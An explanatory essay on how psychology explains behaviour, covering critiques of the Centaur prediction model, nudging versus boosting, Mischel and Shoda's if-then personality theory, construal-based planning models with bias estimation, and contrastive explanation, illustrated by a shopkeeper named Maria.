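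Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, one of two options pays off more often, and halfway through they swap. People notice after several tries and switch. In some runs Centaur never switched, although it had predicted single choices in that task well. A program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice has the same weakness, because it is right nearly every time until the swap. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like simulations on three tasks, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur missed the main pattern in one of them, which measures how people explore unfamiliar options.

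### Does a good prediction explain anything?

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that the language model Centaur does not explain human behaviour. They also report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* mentions that its short-term memory is unlike a person's. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models performed nearly as well as Centaur on one well-known task when given only a description of how the task worked. They compare such models to aeroplanes, which fly but do not explain how birds fly.

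Binz and colleagues give an example of how accurate prediction, which they never claimed was enough, can lead to an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved them. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the rule that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. That rule predicted choices better than the three the original researchers had considered, but much worse than Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted, and found people choosing the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had backed it. They changed the rule to weigh the number of approvals and the experts' reliability together. The new rule predicted as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

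In that example, Centaur helped to identify what was still unexplained, but the explanation came only when someone stated what the participants might be weighing. Oh and Gobet recommend a similar use for their models, estimating how much of people's behaviour in a given experiment is predictable at all. Even an accurate predictor may not help to change behaviour, because past choices, like the falling barometer, may predict what comes next without causing it. Researchers still have to intervene to find out whether they do cause it.

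### Managing people or reasoning with them

Some people object even to nudges that work. The clearest terms for this objection come from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which is about free will and moral responsibility. Strawson distinguishes two attitudes we can take to another person. In the participant attitude, we treat them as someone we can argue with, thank, resent or forgive. In the objective attitude, we see them as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought we could take the objective attitude to anyone for a while, for the sake of policy or relief from the strain of dealing with them, but could not live like that all the time.

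A nudge designed to exploit a bias seems to take the objective attitude. The planner asks what will make employees stay in the pension plan and does not need to give them a reason to stay. If Maria's friend secretly arranged for her lease to lapse unless she renewed it, he would be managing her, even if closing the shop were good for her.

Meaning-based methods don't automatically avoid the objection. Designers of the mindset and belonging exercises usually ask students to write to other students to help them, without saying that the writing is meant to change the writer's own beliefs. The exercises give students something they can consider and reject, such as a claim about how the brain learns. But a planner can still choose a story for its effect, just as they might choose a default.

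In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff argue for another approach, boosting, which teaches people a skill they can use for their own purposes. It therefore needs their cooperation, and they keep the skill afterwards. One example is explaining medical tests with whole numbers. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a scan detects 90% of cases but gives a false positive for 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Only 9 of the 98 women with positive results, or about one in eleven, have cancer. When Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists this problem in percentages, 21% chose the right one of four answers. After a training session, 87% did. That is a large effect, but a question at the end of a class doesn't show what the doctors told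 patients a year later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that nudges suit some people better, such as those who have no time or wish to learn. They think boosts are safer when planners don't know what people want, since a doctor or a saver can use a skill for any goal. Maria's friend could teach her to forecast the shop's costs, and she could use the forecast to close the shop or to work out what keeping her promise would cost.

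Sunstein and Thaler reply that nobody can avoid influencing choices. A pension plan has to do something with employees who return no form, and a cafeteria has to put some food first. If every arrangement influences people, they argue, planners should choose one that most people would approve of on reflection, and leave them free to refuse it. People also can't learn enough about pensions, medicine and energy tariffs to decide each question well. The evidence supports Sunstein and Thaler against the charge of manipulation. A nudge that still works after an honest explanation is much closer to advice than to a trick, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that nudges work just as well when planners disclose them.

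This reply works better for some nudges than for others. It shows that there must be some default, but an employer could also require new staff to tick yes or no. And people can approve of a nudge only if someone has told them about it. Strawson's distinction does not forbid nudges, but it suggests asking planners whether they would be willing to give their reasons to the people concerned.

### What people conclude from an explanation

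The way someone explains a behaviour may also affect whether others think it can change. In *Biology, Society, or Choice* (Nettle, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2023), British adults read about behaviours such as teenage parenthood and judged how easily each could change if each of twelve explanations were true. They thought change would be easiest if people had chosen the behaviour, and hard if it came from genes, hormones or evolution. They thought behaviour caused by culture would be almost as hard to change as behaviour caused by genes. Their ratings were nearer the middle when the explanation was what the behaviour meant to people.

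In a further experiment, 720 people read about murder or teenage parenthood, and most were also given one explanation for it. They then judged how much drugs, education or political reform would help. A biological explanation raised their confidence in drugs and lowered their confidence in education and reform. Psychological and social explanations had no consistent effect, perhaps because people already assumed explanations like these.

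These inferences are not a good guide to what works. Hormone levels can change within hours, and the belonging trial shows how much a person's choices can depend on where they are. Nettle and colleagues did not test explanations in terms of bias, which some people might see as a fixed fact about the brain and others as a bad habit that anyone could drop. So when Maria's friend calls her biased, Maria's sister may think that talking to Maria is pointless, or that Maria only needs to pull herself together, and nobody has measured which reaction is more likely.

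## Can a single account contain both a construal and a bias?

If Maria's savings influenced how she saw her situation, her friend and her sister have each described part of the same process. Several psychologists have proposed theories of this kind. Such theories would meet Weber's demand that an explanation both make sense of an act and identify its causes.

### If this happens, then she does that

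Personality psychologists long treated a trait such as aggressiveness as a general tendency, so they expected a child who was more aggressive than others in one situation to be more aggressive in most. The evidence for this was weak. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study by Theodore Newcomb of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between the boys' behaviour in one situation and in another was about 0.14.

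Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda thought psychologists had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency in people. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), they argue that what stays the same in a person is a set of "if this, then that" patterns, in which the "if" is the situation as the person understands it. One person becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, while another becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. The two may be equally irritable on average, but in different situations.

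Their main evidence came from another summer camp, a six-week treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or temporarily excluded them from an activity. Since most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, the researchers compared each child with the average for each situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than average after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the average, when another child was friendly.

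To test whether such patterns lasted, the researchers split each child's encounters into two sets and compared the patterns in them. If children differed only in their general level of aggression, and the rest was chance, the correlation between the two patterns would average zero. The average was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk, so the patterns were real, though weak for some kinds of behaviour. For verbal aggression the correlation was just as high (0.48) across the three unpleasant situations alone, so the children were not simply reacting to whether an event was pleasant.

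The observers recorded what happened to a child and what the child did, but not how the child saw it. They had picked the five situations after children and staff described people at the camp with remarks such as "when someone teases him about his glasses", so the situations probably meant something to the children. But a child who shouts whenever an adult warns him might be following a habit, whatever he takes the warning to mean.

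*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate what happens to people from how they see it. In one study, 189 people took part in six standardised online group discussions, so they all faced much the same events. Their ratings of the situation still varied with how they said they were feeling and behaving. The researchers found similar links in the daily lives of 1,596 people, though some grew, shrank or reversed depending on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing. They concluded that construal is a primary driver of such links. That seems plausible, but people rated the situation and themselves at the same time, so a bad mood could have affected both ratings.

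Mischel and Shoda's theory also has a place for bias. They note that some people are quicker to take an ambiguous event as an insult, such as an adolescent in a cafeteria queue who takes spilled milk as teasing. If he keeps seeing insults where nobody intended any, he is biased, and the norm he departs from is what the other person meant. But his anger is easy to understand given how he interpreted the event.

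The theory does not specify how strong such a tendency is or predict what a given person will do next. But Mischel and Shoda wrote a computer simulation of 100 people who differed only in how their thoughts and feelings activated one another. Some showed more of a behaviour overall than others, although nothing in the program represented a general tendency towards it. A difference in average behaviour is therefore weak evidence that people have a separate disposition towards that behaviour.

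### Choosing what to keep in mind

A more exact theory comes from research on planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, start from the fact that nobody can think about every detail of a situation. A planner picks a simplified version, which they also call a construal, and makes the best plan for that version. The value of a construal is:

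VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is the construal and π_c is the plan that would be best if c were the whole truth. U is how well that plan works in the real situation. C is the mental effort the construal takes, counted as 1 for each obstacle the planner keeps in mind. VOR stands for "value of representation".

Suppose Maria has to push a loaded trolley from the back door to the counter. The first aisle takes 8 steps, but a pallet blocks it. The second takes 10, but a ladder blocks it. The third takes 12 and is clear. Some paint tins stand in a corner, out of the way. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and getting the trolley stuck carries a penalty of 100.

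| What Maria keeps in mind | Aisle she plans to use | U | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Pallet | Second | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| Pallet and ladder | Third | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| Pallet, ladder and tins | Third | −12 | 3 | −15 |

The other four combinations leave out the pallet or the ladder, so they also end with a stuck trolley. Maria does best if she remembers the pallet and the ladder and forgets the tins. She should remember the ladder even though she goes nowhere near it, because it is why she avoids the second aisle.

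A mistake can also be the best choice under the formula. Suppose a patch of oil in the third aisle slows the trolley by half a step, and Maria could avoid it without taking extra steps if she thought of it. The formula counts 1 against keeping the oil in mind, which would save only 0.5, so she does better to forget it and push the trolley through. An onlooker might call her careless, but by this standard she has used her attention well.

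To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had people steer a dot through mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. They then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and generally reported being more aware of those that, according to the formula, they should keep in mind. Later mazes included obstacles that, like Maria's ladder, were far from the best path but important for choosing it. The formula also predicted how well people remembered which obstacles had been there.

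People might remember an obstacle just because they had looked at it or steered past it. The researchers showed the same patterns to new participants for the same length of time, without asking them to plan a route. Another group followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. What these groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered. The formula also remained a useful predictor when the researchers included ten other possible predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the path.

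These results suggest that people attend to what matters for their plans, but they don't show how people work out what matters. To calculate the values in the table, Maria would already have to know which aisles were blocked. Ho and colleagues say that their calculation describes the best construal, not the steps people take to reach one. A rival model in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) did better on two of their experiments, in which people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them. Its predictions of which obstacles people would look at correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the original formula. People cannot know whether a hidden obstacle matters until they have looked at it, so this was a hard test for a theory that assumes full knowledge of the obstacles.

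### Adding a bias

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, added a bias to this theory. The probability that a person forms construal C in situation s is proportional to:

e^(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

The number e is about 2.72, so a construal that scores one point more than another is about 2.72 times as likely. H is the bias. For a bias about ladders, H is the number of ladders in the construal multiplied by a weight, λ, which is positive if the person tends to notice ladders and negative if they tend to overlook them. After forming a construal, the person follows the best plan for it.

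Researchers cannot see the construal, so they have to estimate the bias from what the person does:

1. They choose a possible value for λ.
2. For each construal, they calculate how likely a person with that λ would be to form it, and how likely someone who had formed it would be to act as this person did.
3. They multiply the two probabilities and add up the results for all the construals.
4. They repeat this for other values of λ and keep the one that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

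Suppose Maria tends to overlook ladders because they are always lying about the shop. With a λ of −10, the construal with the pallet and the ladder scores −14 − 10 = −24. This is still much better than −100, so she remembers the ladder and takes the third aisle. She does the same with a λ of −50, so someone watching the trolley could not tell that bias from no bias. She begins to forget the ladder and get stuck only when λ reaches about −86.

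Banerjee and colleagues had the same difficulty in their tests. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a simple grid with traffic cones, patches of ice and parked cars, and gave each driver a random bias about each kind of object. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. From 125 trips per driver, the method recovered the biases about cones and ice well, but did poorly on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers mostly noticed one whatever their bias. The biases that would do the most harm may therefore be the hardest to detect, at least until they are strong enough to cause an accident.

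They also tried a standard method called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value by assuming that they take in everything relevant. They applied it to a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice, and allowed for the possibility that the driver enjoyed driving on ice. The closest match the method found was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes never reached its destination. The researchers had looked for a case in which the standard method would fail, so the result does not show how often it fails.

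Finally, they simulated 215 drivers in ten road scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. Each driver attended to only one other vehicle at a time, and the method reliably recovered the drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving each. All the drivers in these tests were computer programs that followed the equation, so the tests show that the method can find a bias if people choose construals in this way, which has yet to be tested on real drivers. The method also took the drivers' values as known. If it had to estimate both values and biases, it would be subject to the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved on what can be inferred from choices.

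### What "bias" means here

In this theory, a bias influences what a person notices, and the person then acts sensibly on what they have noticed. The bias need not be a fault. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not. Ho suggests in *How do people see, simplify and solve problems* that knowing the queen is the strongest piece might bias a chess player towards construals that include it. This use of "bias" is close to Johnson's, which also allows a bias to be helpful.

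People can also depart from the best plan without a bias of this kind, as Maria does when she forgets the oil. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, a 2023 paper by Ho and two colleagues, proposes that people sometimes get stuck in one way of seeing a problem because changing to another takes effort. A bias explanation that only names the departure does not distinguish these causes.

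If the sunk-cost tendency works this way, Maria's spending might draw her attention to the new shelves every morning and away from the accounts. Opening the shop would then make sense given what she had in mind.

### A promise is not an obstacle

An interpretivist could object that this account leaves out most of what construal means. The mazes worked because every participant took the blue shapes to be obstacles. Maria and her brother could both listen closely to their father's last words and notice the same things, yet she could hear a request for a promise while he heard a tired man hoping aloud. Likewise, a boy who sees spilled milk as an accident has noticed the same milk as a boy who sees it as an insult. And the shared practice that, for Winch, makes a promise possible is not another object in the stockroom.

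The modeller can reply that the list need not contain objects. In the general version of Ho and colleagues' theory, a construal is a set of causes and their effects, such as "if I pull the table, it will hit the sofa". Maria's construal could include "if I close the shop, I will have let my father down" while her brother's did not. Banerjee and colleagues used objects because they make the calculation easier.

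This reply meets part of the objection, since people can now attend to the same words and draw different consequences from them. But the theory also assumes that a construal changes only what people expect to happen, not what they value. Maria would have to care about keeping this promise before she had construed anything as a promise. The planner also chooses among construals by how well they work in the real situation. That makes it hard to represent someone like Othello, whose construal is false and ruins him, unless a strong bias pushes him towards it, and then the bias explains most of what he does. Researchers also have to write down the possible causes and effects in advance. To include insults and promises, they first have to find out what counts as one among the people they are studying, which is the interpretivist's work.

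### Rather than what?

Even if both explanations are true, people may feel that they have to choose between them. Sera Schwarz, in *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation*, imagines a student who fails an exam entirely on one difficult book by Hegel. The student could say that she failed because the exam was about Hegel, or because she had not studied Hegel. Each explanation is true only because the other is, yet they suggest different complaints and different remedies. In Schwarz's view, an explanation also conveys what the "real problem" is, and it is harder to accept two real problems than two causes. This may be why, in studies Schwarz reviews, clinicians still tended to think that a condition with a strong biological basis could not also have a strong psychological one, even after repeatedly reading that the causes of mental illness overlap.

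Calling Maria biased implies that her judgement needs correcting, while citing the promise implies that there is an obligation she should weigh. Her friend and her sister could agree on every cause and still disagree about whether the real problem is the bias or the promise.

To see whether they also disagree about the causes, we can ask what each explanation contrasts her action with. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it instead of leaving it, why he ate the apple instead of another fruit, or why Adam ate it and not someone else. If we ask why Schwarz's student failed when others passed the same exam, the answer is that she had not studied Hegel, but if we ask why she failed this exam after passing others, the answer is that this one was about Hegel. Explanations of why one thing happened rather than another are called contrastive,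 and two of them can compete only if they involve the same contrast.

Personality psychologists had a long dispute of this sort about whether the person or the situation explains behaviour. As Mischel describes it, the more one explained, the less the other seemed to explain. He and Shoda compare average levels of behaviour to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it does not explain a change in the weather. In the same way, a child's general level of aggression may explain why he gets into more fights than his brother, but not why he fights when an adult warns him rather than when another child wants to play.

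The sister's explanation therefore competes only with the friend's claim that the savings are why Maria stayed open rather than closing. It does not compete with the sunk-cost experiments, which are about why more people persist when they have paid more.

A finding about groups still has some bearing on one person. Suppose that 200 people own failing shops, and a coin toss decides which 100 must pay for a refit that does nothing for trade. Two years later, 40 of those who paid are still open, against 30 of those who did not. The payment seems to have kept about ten extra shops open. The other 30 who paid and stayed open would probably have carried on anyway, because of a promise, a hope or the lack of another job. If paying never led anyone to close, the chance that it made the difference for a particular owner who paid and stayed open is 10 in 40, or one in four. Maria's friend could start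 from that figure, but to raise it he would need to know something about Maria that made her more like the ten than the thirty.
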